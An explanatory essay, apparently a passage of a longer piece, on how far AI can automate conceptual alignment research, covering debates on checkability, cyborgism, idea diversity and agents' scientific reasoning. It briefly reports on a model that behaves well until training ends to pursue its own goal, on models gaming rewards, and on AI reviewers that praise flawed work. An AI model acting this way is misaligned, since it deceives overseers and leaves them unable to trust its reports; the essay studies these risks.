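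Carlsmith had already noted in the essay that such signals are slow and scarce, which makes them hard to train on. The commenter answered that people reached the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings. This is a fair point about business and engineering, but it doesn't help much with conceptual research. A definition of agency can't be tested against sales figures, and a forecast about 2050 can't be checked soon enough to be useful. The commenter didn't expect the method to work for alignment either, since the failure that matters there is a catastrophe.

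### Two concessions

Carlsmith conceded that nobody yet knew whether conceptual research would be much harder to automate in practice. In 2025, he already found the best models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and useful for thinking through conceptual questions. Developers had no reliable way to score philosophical truth, so the models probably picked up this skill from human writing and training on other tasks.

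Carlsmith considers the possibility that developers will train AI on tasks with clear measures of success until it becomes good at everything else too. If that works, checkability will no longer decide whether AI can do conceptual research, only whether people can tell that the research is good. Carlsmith worries that this approach may require much more powerful systems, which are also more likely to scheme.

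He also concedes that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. A biologist may need months to grow cells and test a drug, while an AI philosopher can criticise a draft and write the next one within minutes. But people still need just as long to judge each draft. A reader who needs a day for each essay would take almost three years to get through a thousand that a system wrote overnight.

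### How much conceptual thinking does science need?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the neurotransmitter example, in which one of two research teams had probably not measured what it thought it had. LessWrong collects his side of the discussion in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*. In a separate comment there, he wrote that he assumes by default that any empirical machine-learning paper contains this kind of mistake.

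Wentworth concluded from the example that training an AI system on experimental results and proofs would not make it a good scientist unless the training also happened to make it good at conceptual thinking. Wentworth also concluded that companies have a reason to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because they want AI that can do science.

Carlsmith agreed with the second conclusion and took some comfort from it. If biology needs the same kind of thinking as most alignment research, the effort to automate biology should help alignment too. This reasoning doesn't cover the part of alignment research that resembles philosophy and futurism, where a company can't use a laboratory result to check whether its AI has improved.

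Another commenter called the three kinds of research an unnecessary distraction and argued that what matters is how easy progress is to verify. According to the commenter, people can judge an idea by collecting new evidence or by using their own sense of whether it is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know. Some scientists are good enough at the second to work out the truth from hints, and they then collect evidence until everybody else has to give in, as happened with plate tectonics. The commenter said philosophers can't force agreement this way, so bad ideas survive, and people who hold them can rise in the field and hire others like themselves.

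Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what matters in the end, but replied that it is still important to know what makes something easy to verify, and that experiments and formal methods are among the most important factors.

The scale is probably the better tool for predicting what AI can take over. Some conceptual work is quite easy to check, since a philosophical argument may contain a plain contradiction, as Gödel's did. Some mathematics is hard to check by eye, like the Unique Games proof that its most qualified reader found almost unreadable. But the two factors are still needed to work out where a new piece of research belongs on the scale.

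### Confirming a flaw and confirming its absence

Wentworth's sharpest objection was that verification doesn't catch what an AI system leaves out. If a researcher asks whether a paper is missing an important concept and the system names one, the researcher can usually check that it is right, but if the system answers that the paper looks good, the researcher can't check that nothing is missing. Wentworth wrote that language models had already sometimes praised a model of his without mentioning a basic confusion in it.

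The same asymmetry affects training. If a paper has ten serious flaws and an AI reviewer finds two of them, the reviewer gets full marks because both objections are correct. It should lose marks for the eight it missed, but nobody has a list of them. Training can therefore teach a reviewer to make correct objections without teaching it to find most of a paper's flaws.

The value of a clean review depends on the share of flawed papers the reviewer catches. Suppose half of all papers have a serious flaw and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer catches 80% of flawed papers, a paper that passes still has a 17% chance of being flawed. If it catches only 20%, the chance is 44%, barely lower than the 50% before the review. A clean review reads the same in both cases, so the reader can't tell from it how reliable the reviewer is.

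In mathematics, a proof checker largely removes the problem of overlooked gaps, because it accepts a proof only if the derivation has none. No reader can give the same guarantee for an essay. People can estimate how often an AI reviewer catches errors in essays by planting some, but planted errors may be easier to find than those that the author and all the early readers missed.

A third commenter suggested that it might be enough for the AI system to mention the considerations it already knew about, or to be not much worse than human researchers at raising important ones. The commenter also hoped that heavy training would make a model's coverage good enough. johnswentworth replied that "hope" was a good word for plans that "rely on an unverifiable assumption in order to work". He added that heavy reinforcement learning was giving pretty bad results because models learned to game the reward.

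Carlsmith answered that, as long as the AI isn't scheming, this is much the same problem as getting good suggestions from AI in other fields. If a developer asks for a new model design that makes training more efficient, a test can confirm that a proposed design works, but no test can show that the AI has thought of the best one. Carlsmith was looking for reasons alignment would be harder to automate than AI capabilities research, and general pessimism about reinforcement learning was not one.

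The comparison works better for the difficulty of training than for the harm an omission can do. If an AI system fails to suggest a better design, the developer loses some efficiency. If it overlooks a hole in the argument that a powerful system is safe, the developer may deploy that system. Carlsmith similarly notes in his essay that developers can repeat a failed training run but perhaps not a failed safety argument.

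By the end of the exchange, the two mostly agreed. Wentworth expected that if heavy reinforcement learning did not make AI good at conceptual work, it would not make AI very good at normal science either. As of 2026, models solve famous mathematics problems and sometimes invent a concept along the way, so either they have learned a fair amount of conceptual thinking or mathematics requires less of it than Wentworth's biology does. In both cases, his question about omissions remains open.

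### Crossing style with checkability

Style and checkability are easy to confuse because the most familiar examples vary both at once. A theorem comes from a framework and is easy to check, while a philosophical search is exploratory and hard to check. All four combinations exist in alignment research:

| | Experiments or proofs can check it | Mainly argument has to judge it |
| --- | --- | --- |
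| Framework-driven elaboration | A theorem in infra-Bayesianism | A threat model derived from fixed assumptions that nobody can test yet |
| Iterative exploration | Exploratory experiments on AI models | The search for a definition of agency |

Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of agents that reason with sets of probability distributions, has theorems at every level of difficulty. An easy one concerns an agent that values each bet at its lowest expected payoff. Suppose the agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. A bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents to the agent, and so is a bet that pays $1 on tails. The two bets together are worth $1, because one of them always pays.

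If a bet's value is its worst-case expected payoff over a set of distributions, two bets together are never worth less than the sum of their separate values. Under any distribution in the set, the pair's expected payoff is the sum of the two bets' expected payoffs, each of which is at least that bet's worst case. A proof checker could confirm this instantly, so the checkability view predicts that such work will be easy for AI. The case for framework-driven work predicts the same, so AI's success with theorems can't show which is right.

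The upper right cell is more useful because the two views disagree about it. Carlsmith lists a 2019 analysis of learned optimization by Evan Hubinger and colleagues as conceptual research. One of its central concerns rests on the assumptions that training selects models by their behaviour, that a capable model may have acquired a goal its developers didn't intend, and that this model may understand it is in training. Such a model could serve its own goal best by behaving well until training ends, so selection by behaviour would fail to separate it from a model with the intended goal.

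The deduction is short, and an AI system could produce a hundred variants of it by changing the assumptions. In 2019, though, researchers had no good way to test whether real training would ever satisfy those assumptions. This is promising work for AI if style decides, because the task is to derive what follows from fixed assumptions. But if checkability decides, AI will produce plenty of threat models, and people will struggle to tell which ones deserve attention or to train a system that can.

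Exploratory experiments are the reverse case. One of Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research is a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. A researcher may then drop the original question and ask a new one, such as whether the bad code matters or only the apparent intention behind it. Each new question still leads to an experiment. These experiments are also unusually easy to run, since researchers can read and change anything inside a model and, unlike biologists, don't have to wait for cells to grow. If checkability decides, AI should do well at this work.

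The search for a definition of agency has neither advantage. Defining an agent as anything that moves towards a goal would include a ball rolling downhill. A 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, another of Carlsmith's examples, roughly defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. This excludes the ball, but it also seems to exclude a simple thermostat, which would keep switching on the heater even if the heater cooled the room. Whether that is a fault depends on what the definition is for, and no experiment can settle it. AI should find this kind of work hard, but no harder than the threat model if checkability is all that matters.

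So far, the evidence fits the checkability view fairly well. In the left-hand column, AI has succeeded with both theorems (top) and experiments (bottom). The experimental evidence is incomplete because the Anthropic agents could choose their methods but could not change their question.

The right-hand column has much less evidence because an AI system's successes are hard to count when its results are hard to check. This complicates the view, since a model could already be good at finding definitions of agency without anyone having a quick way to notice. People also tend to give AI the problems whose results they can measure, so a list of its successes would lean towards checkable work even if AI were equally good at everything.

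### Do frameworks create checks?

Even if checkability determines how easily AI assistants can automate research, style could still matter by changing how checkable the research is. Garrabrant's definitions, for example, turn a vague question about whether one event depends on another into one whose answer a program can compute. A comparison that holds checkability fixed leaves out this effect, which may be a framework's main contribution.

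Frameworks also provide checks along the way. Suppose a result takes five steps and each attempt at a step has an even chance of being right. A researcher who can check every step before moving on needs ten attempts on average. A researcher who can check only the finished result needs all five steps to be right in the same run, which takes an average of 32 runs, or 160 attempts. The finished result is equally checkable in both cases, so the difference comes from the checks along the way. An explorer often has to wait even longer for a check, because the value of an early attempt may depend on what it leads to.

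A framework can even solve part of Wentworth's problem. A program that lists the factorizations of a small set can go through every possibility and prove that none is missing. But it can't confirm that factorizations were the right thing to list. In his talk on automating alignment, Carlsmith said that when conceptual alignment research uses mathematics, the main contribution is usually to have captured something important in a formal system, not the mathematics itself. If so, the checks a framework creates mostly cover the less important part of the work.

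Even when readers can judge a result only by argument, a framework can save them time. If a threat model states its three assumptions, critics can examine each one, while the assumptions behind a long series of revised essays may be hard to find. However, a valid derivation can make a doubtful conclusion look better supported than it is.

Exploration can also create checks. Nobody could test how people will supervise AI systems smarter than they are until someone thought of using a weak model in place of the people. That gave Anthropic's agents a score to improve. Whether a weak model resembles a human supervisor closely enough is still debatable. Most of the conceptual work was in finding this substitution, and people did that before the agents started.

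## The case that people must supply the concepts

Some researchers think the bottleneck in both styles of research is finding a concept worth working with, such as the weak model that stood in for human supervisors. They think machines can derive the consequences of a framework and make any number of attempts at a vague problem, but that people have to supply the concept that makes the effort worthwhile.

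If people must supply the concepts, how easily AI assistants can automate a style of research depends mainly on how often it needs a new concept. Framework-driven elaboration needs one at the start, while iterative exploration may need one every few weeks.

### Wentworth's thermometer

Wentworth (2022) began *What makes a good measurement device* by observing that every measuring instrument automates a piece of research. A thermometer, for example, replaces the person who sticks a finger in something to find out how hot it is.

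He used this to criticise a common proposal for automating interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Under the proposal, researchers examine parts of a network and write down what each seems to do, then developers train another network to write such explanations. The equivalent for heat would be to have people touch many objects, record how hot each one felt, and train a network to predict their reports.

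Such a network could predict the reports very well and still be a bad thermometer. A metal spoon and a wooden spoon from the same drawer have the same temperature, but the metal one feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. The network would learn to label the metal spoon colder. A thermometer gives the same reading for both, and neither spoon warms up when someone presses them together.

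Wentworth attributes the thermometer's usefulness to two features. Its output is a single number, which anyone can compare with other readings, and that number predicts what will happen in many different situations. For example, when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools and the other warms. Somebody had to notice that one number could do all this before anyone could build a good thermometer. Wentworth thinks most of the value came from noticing the pattern, and much less from automating the measurement.

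Researchers also can't choose such patterns freely. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth argued that the problem determines the good ways to divide it. In one of his examples, a manager approves a change that will make an office building shake constantly. The change doesn't affect the budget for office space, so the manager sees no need to check with another team. A laboratory that splits a conceptual problem among a hundred AI agents could make the same mistake if nobody first works out which parts affect each other.

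The argument applies to both styles. A system that imitates how researchers write could prove theorems about a badly chosen definition, or try a hundred definitions of agency, without getting any closer to the right concept.

But in 2022, Wentworth could imagine software finding concepts too, for example by taking readings from hundreds of sensors on a piston and working out that pressure, volume and temperature summarise them. He objected to automating a step before anyone understood what made it valuable. Temperature is also an unusually favourable example, because people can test the concept by touching two objects together. Nobody has a comparable test for a definition of agency, so a person, like software, could find the right definition without knowing it.

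### Too little to learn from

In 2022, people often doubted that models could help with concepts because there were too few examples to learn from. Google's language model Minerva had recently learned to solve hard mathematics problems from a large collection of technical text. A commenter in an online discussion about automating alignment research put the amount needed at 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). All the alignment research at the time came to about 100 million tokens, and little of it consisted of clear and correct solutions.

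In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), the alignment researcher Abram Demski described an experience that seemed to fit this view. A model's code would eventually work if he kept pointing out the problems, but when he discussed his own field, a mathematical kind of philosophy, he got "garbage". The models agreed with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him. He thought the lack of data might be an important reason, but he wasn't sure, since both tasks involve translating ordinary language into a formal one. He also suggested that models might have helped him more with code because they help beginners more than experts, and he was perhaps a worse programmer than safety researcher.

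In mathematics, developers have since got around the shortage with reinforcement learning. Software can grade a model's attempts, so nobody has to write out solutions first. A mathematician who works in AI described this process in a comment on Kaufman's *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) and could not think of a way to use it for philosophy, which software can't grade.

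The data argument has failed as a general forecast, since models now prove theorems whose proofs nobody had written down. It may still hold for concept formation, where human examples are harder to replace, though a model that has learned to reason on other subjects may need only a few.

### "Conceptually stale" mathematics

In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis argued in 2026 that AI mathematics was still "conceptually stale". Ruthenis applied this criticism even to an AI construction that settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, although the question had long carried a $1 million prize. According to Ruthenis, the AI results were all counterexamples or similar constructions, extremely laborious to assemble but made from known pieces in predictable ways. Because a new concept can be small, Ruthenis found it significant that models had produced such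 a large result before even a minor conceptual insight.

A commenter suggested recognising conceptual novelty by its effect on readers. The commenter said that the best mathematicians' work confuses readers for days or weeks, and that they gradually acquire new ways of thinking and usually new words. The commenter thought AI mathematics didn't have this effect, because a reader with the right background could immediately understand what the model had done.

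The record up to December 2026 doesn't support such a sweeping verdict. Most of OpenAI's October results were not counterexamples. Moshkovitz, who had about as much relevant background as anyone, found the code in the Unique Games proof completely new. She also found the paper difficult to read, but that is weaker evidence against the verdict because the commenter made an exception for bad explanations.

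The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to finding the concept that turns a vague worry into a precise question. The results don't show that a model can do this, because people had already stated these problems precisely.

### Cyborgism

If people are better at recognising a good concept and models are better at producing many candidates, the two might do well to work together closely. Kees and Janus (2023) proposed this for alignment research in *Cyborgism*. They wanted a person to steer a model's output continuously, almost as an extension of the person's own thinking. They did not want researchers to hand tasks to an autonomous assistant, partly because building better autonomous assistants could bring dangerous AI closer.

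Kees and Janus preferred base models, which have been trained only to predict text, not to be helpful. A base model easily drifts off topic and can continue a text in very different directions. They considered this an advantage, since the model would contribute variety and the person would contribute the purpose. They also thought that training a model to be a well-behaved assistant made its output less varied.

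Their main example of a suitable tool was Loom, a program that stores text as a tree:

1. The person writes an opening, and the model generates several continuations.
2. The person keeps one, edits it, or rejects them all and asks for more.
3. The model continues from the chosen text.
4. The person can return to any earlier point and grow a new branch.

Janus built an early interface that displayed up to a dozen continuations at once. Someone who picks one of 12 continuations 20 times selects one of 12²⁰ paths, or nearly 4 billion trillion, without writing a word. Many of those paths would differ only trivially, but the choices still give a person a lot of influence over the text, which they can use to pursue an idea that is too vague to put into an instruction.

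Cyborgism, in which a person chooses among a language model's continuations, suits exploration better than framework-driven work. Choosing is much of the work in a palimpsest, but a person has less reason to do it in a proof, where software can discard the wrong continuations.

The evidence that this way of working speeds up research is mostly anecdotal, as Kees and Janus acknowledged. Janus had worked intensively for about six months with GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, and reported that it was too weak to directly help much with alignment research. The main benefit was a better understanding of such models. Commenters also questioned whether the person would stay in control, since reading a model's text for hours can change what the person thinks.

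Kees and Janus themselves warned that developers would be tempted to record the person's choices and train a model to make them, which would automate the steering too. Wentworth's thermometer example suggests a problem with this. A model trained on a researcher's choices learns which ideas the researcher finds promising, whether or not they are, just as the network trained on reports of heat learns which spoon feels cold.

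### What an assistant can take over

At the end of 2026, a reasonable division of labour looks like this:

| Step | Framework-driven elaboration | Iterative exploration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a question | AI lists questions the framework leaves open; a person picks the ones that matter | AI helps put a vague worry into words; a person decides whether it is still the right worry |
| Gathering sources | AI does nearly all of it | AI does most of it, but has to start again when the question changes |
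| Proposing a framing | A person does this, mostly at the start | AI offers candidates; a person chooses one or supplies a better one |
| Deriving consequences | AI does nearly all of it where software can check the result | AI sketches them quickly; a person has to read the sketches |
| Finding objections | AI finds contradictions and counterexamples | AI finds standard objections; a person judges which are serious |
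| Revising | AI repairs proofs | AI rewrites the text; a person decides which ideas to give up |
| Writing up | AI does most of it | AI improves the wording, but a person may need to write in order to think |

The clearest reports of time saved come from computational work. In March 2026, the computer scientist Colin Raffel had a cheap Google model write, debug and launch some experiments, which took 15 minutes and cost less than a dollar. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (2026), Raffel estimated that the same work would have taken him or a student a day or two. The cosmologist Selim Hotinli uses models as reviewers and engineering assistants but verifies every result himself, according to *Research Workflow* (2026). Deriving consequences within a conceptual framework resembles this work when software can run or check the derivation.

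The evidence on choosing a question is weaker. MIDAS's *Research Planning and Hypothesis Development with AI*, a guide from a data science institute at the University of Michigan, recommends thinking out loud with an AI system, because people who try to explain an idea to it discover where they can't be precise. The guide leaves the researcher to judge what is worth pursuing. The NESS (2026), a science blog, described a study in which students spent a semester developing a research question with AI in eight fixed steps. On average, they said every step had helped a lot, but this doesn't show that their questions were good.

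Philosophers disagree most about automating objections and writing. A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, replying to Kaufman, wrote that much of philosophy is "combinatorial mapping", in which one takes a claim, tries objections until one works, then looks for a variant that survives it. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at this because it is largely mechanical and the main difficulty is the number of combinations. That seems right for mapping a known debate, but it is less convincing when it would be more useful to stop defending the claim and ask a different question.

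The philosopher P.D. Magnus often starts a paper with a conclusion in mind, spells out the argument and finds that he no longer believes the conclusion. In *Offloading to AI Means Not Doing Philosophy* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he argues that people who let a model fill in the details avoid finding out what they think. An explorer who has a model do the writing can therefore miss out on the exploration. Someone who has a model write up a theorem loses less, because the proof has already settled the conclusion.

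Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that an expert's decision to write a text is evidence that its view deserves attention. This evidence is weaker if a model wrote the text. Such evidence matters more for a new framing than for a theorem, which readers can check without knowing who wrote it.

### Why exploration needs more context

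An assistant needs a framework's current definitions and results to extend it, but to continue an exploration it also needs the abandoned versions and the reasons they were abandoned. If a researcher dropped a definition of agency because it counted a ball rolling downhill as an agent, an assistant that sees only the latest draft may propose the same definition again in different words.

An assistant needs more than a list of rejected definitions, because the reasons for rejecting them can stop applying. For example, a researcher might reject the third version of a definition of "agent" because it excludes companies, then later decide that companies shouldn't count as agents. The third version is then worth another look. An assistant can notice this only if it knows why the researcher rejected that version and that the reason no longer applies, and researchers seldom write either down. Even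 Loom, which can keep every branch, doesn't automatically record why the person left one.

Demski wanted tools that would let users correct specific parts of a model's answer and have it remember the correction, so that the two could build up a shared context. This would help, but a small study suggests that supplying context is only part of the problem. Sood, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *What makes LLM-generated Answers Valuable for Research Problem Reframing?*, had seven research students take notes on papers they knew and write three open questions each. A model then produced 27 answers per student using three methods:

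- The first gave the model only the student's question and research interest.
- The second added the student's notes and summaries of the papers.
- The third used the same material, but had the model first examine earlier attempts at the problem, what made it hard, and its wider context before proposing a framing.

Each student picked the nine most interesting answers. Each method produced 63 answers, and the students picked 17 from the first method, 17 from the second and 29 from the third. The notes therefore made no difference until the model worked through them in a useful order, which included asking what people had already tried.

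Seven students are too few for firm conclusions, and an answer may be interesting without ever changing the question anyone asks. The student whose papers were mostly theoretical and philosophical found none of the answers surprising or inspiring. Sood and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which more than 280 designers produced no better framings with AI help than without it. Both studies used models well behind those of late 2026, so they are better evidence of what the difficulty is than of how large it is now.

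### How much time could this save?

The value of automating everything except the framing depends on how much time the framing takes. If a person must do a share *f* of the work and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *k*).

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Suppose framing takes 10% of the time in a framework-driven project and 30% in an exploratory one, where reframing recurs. Raffel's example suggests a *k* of about 32, if 15 minutes replace one eight-hour day.

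| Share of time spent on framing | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 32 times faster | Rest takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Even an infinitely fast assistant makes the explorer only about 3.3 times faster, compared with ten times for the person with a framework. The explorer also gains little from better assistants of the same kind, since replacing one that is 10 times faster with one that is instant raises the overall speedup only from 2.7 to 3.3 times.

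The gap would widen if several projects shared a framework. If one framing takes 10 days and supports ten papers that each need 90 days of further work, framing is only about 1% of the total, and the limit on the speedup from automating the rest rises to 91 times. An explorer who changes the question can't spread the framing time across papers this way. Sharing a framework helps little if the framing is bad, because all ten papers depend on it.

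Reading the assistant's output would lower both limits, to 5 and 2.5 if it takes a tenth of the original project time. The limit for exploration could fall further if, as Magnus's experience suggests, people find their next framing while working out the last one. If framing takes 50% longer without that work, its share rises from 30% to 45% of the original time, and the limit falls to 2.2 even before counting reading time.

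It is hard to say what share of their time researchers spend on framing, because they often do it during other tasks. One alignment researcher estimated in 2022 that writing and editing blog posts took 45% of their time, but much of that was "figuring things out as I go", which would be recorded as writing on a time sheet.

### When models propose the framings

The limits of 10 and 3.3 no longer apply if AI can also help with the framing. If it halves the time people spend on framing and makes everything else instant, the limits double to 20 and 6.7. AI doesn't need to replace the person's judgement to do this.

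There are good reasons to expect some such help. Khanna and his co-authors credited AI with the main ideas of their minimum spanning tree algorithm. Raffel had heard that models were worse at coming up with ideas than at running experiments, but suspected this might soon change. In 2024, some people told Demski that a model able to help with his research would be capable enough to kill everyone. He answered that people with a similar outlook would have said the same about programming a few years earlier.

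A commenter replying to Ruthenis proposed a harder test than solving another open problem. Developers would train a large model on data without general relativity, give it one textbook on the subject, and assign it research tasks suitable for a good graduate student. The commenter expected the model to fail, because the difficult part of such research is finding the right conceptual setup. Success would show that a model can learn an unfamiliar way of thinking and use it to frame problems, though Einstein would still have supplied the main concept.

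Models could also be useful long before their framings are as good as an expert's, if researchers could recognise the good ones quickly. If a researcher can judge a one-paragraph framing in five minutes, and one in 50 is good, finding a good one takes a little over four hours. That would save a lot of time for anyone who normally needs months. But five minutes is rarely enough to recognise a good framing, even though it is often enough to reject one. Someone who spent five minutes reading Garrabrant's definition of a factored set would probably not realise that it had anything to do with time.

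## Do models vary and revise their ideas?

A researcher who reads 50 framings to find a good one needs them to differ. If a model just rewords the same framing 50 times, she wastes four hours reading them. A system that explores without her also has to notice when an idea has failed and drop it. Framework-driven elaboration needs less of both abilities, because when a proof fails, the model can try another argument and keep the same definitions.

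### How alike are models' answers?

The best-known evidence on variety comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, which is close to 1 if the answers mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

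When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote word-for-word identical mottos for a social media page. The models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so they are now about two years old.

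*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found the figure of 0.8 less alarming than it looks. The original study's reference value of 0.1 to 0.2 came from answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

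They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study includes human answers as a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected AI had written most of them.

Asking for originality helped only a little. When the model was prompted to be a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy) rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be noise.

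### Research ideas before and after execution

Metaphors are a weak guide to research because a new research idea also has to be useful. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 natural language processing researchers, who wrote one each, with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same seven topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their source. The 79 expert reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

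The system generated 4,000 ideas for each topic and ranked them to find the best. The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them, but only about 5% of the ideas were left after a program removed near-duplicates.

This is a problem for the argument that many attempts can replace taste. An agent whose ideas work only 2% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in 110 independent attempts. But if only 5% of those attempts are distinct, it has made about six, and its chance falls to 11%. The actual loss would be smaller, because duplicates become more common as a list gets longer, so the first 110 ideas would contain fewer of them.

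The same three researchers then tested whether the ideas were any good. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, 24 of them from the AI system and 19 from people. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

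| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After execution, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower, but with only 43 projects that difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that those ideas were worse than the human ones. This is a problem for conceptual research, where there is often nothing to execute and readers may have only their first impression to judge by.

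The rules also prevented participants from changing an idea's core method, so the experiment compared first ideas. An AI system that could revise its ideas after a bad result might have done better.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but later studies have mostly found the same lack of variety. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared ideas that people and models developed from similar sets of earlier papers. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range of types and tended to combine existing work. This held across model families and scientific fields.

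The clearest improvement is in a less demanding task, coming up with ideas for student products costing under $50. Ulrich (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found that newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Pooling ideas from several companies' models, or giving a model different personas and constraints, made the ideas almost as varied as people's.

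*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that independent sessions with a model give less varied ideas than independent groups of people. But a single researcher who had to write 50 ideas would probably repeat herself too. So a laboratory that replaces one researcher with a model may lose little variety, while a field in which everyone consults the same model could lose a lot.

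Some of the sameness comes from how people set up the task. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), models that had to borrow solutions from other fields kept returning to the same seven or eight. The results were more varied when the models first looked for analogies to the problem. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) examined 45,000 ideas from ten open-weight models. Ideas based on the same papers became more alike, but giving the model different sets of papers could broaden the range. A team that gives every agent the same survey should therefore expect similar ideas.

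### Does AI use narrow a field?

Researchers who use AI could also crowd into the same topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI.

To measure breadth, researchers placed each paper in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its most distant paper. This distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The AI papers were also more concentrated on certain topics, and papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often.

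Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. If AI is partly responsible for the difference, scientists have a personal reason to make choices that narrow their field.

The 4.63% difference is small, and it is between AI papers and other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole shrank by that much. Most of the period studied predates language models, and the AI was largely conventional machine learning. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Data availability was the factor that best matched the concentration. If that is the reason, conceptual research may lose out, since it has hardly any data to attract AI users.

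AI can also push research toward little-studied subjects. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supplied data on proteins that few people had studied. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. They saw no such shift in early drug development.

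*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reported that research using AI tends to be more novel, depending on how scientists adopt it. This is compatible with narrowing, because each paper can be new in some way while the papers as a group become more similar. These three studies provide little evidence about an agent that chooses its own questions, because people chose the topics.

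### Do agents give up refuted ideas?

The largest study of revision is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than 25,000 runs by agents in eight scientific domains. Some tasks only required carrying out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution by adding chemicals and watching for colour changes or solid deposits.

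The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For a sample of the runs, a model labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a change of belief and so on. The researchers checked its labels on 25 runs and found that they agreed with human labels about 96% of the time. The patterns in the sample were:

| What happened in the run | Share of runs |
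| --- | --- |
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all sampled runs, not just those in which a hypothesis was refuted. An agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise, and one that follows a known procedure may not need a hypothesis. The 68% is harder to excuse, because even on the tasks that required hypotheses, where evidence should matter most, agents ignored some of it in 60% of runs.

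These models are at least a generation old, so the figures could be out of date. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) more recently tested agents running models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5. It took questions meant to be answered from data, then removed or reversed the evidence for the correct answer. An agent that relied on the data should then have said it couldn't tell, or changed its answer.

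When the evidence supported the opposite answer, agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept their original answer in 30%. When the evidence was missing, agents said in only 35% of runs that the data could not answer the question, and in 84% of those they gave the original answer anyway. Agents therefore recognised the problem and didn't give the original answer in only about 6% of these runs.

A scientist may have good reason to distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but most of the runs that kept the old answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. The two studies measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the newer models have improved, only that the problem has not disappeared.

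### Drifting away and patching up

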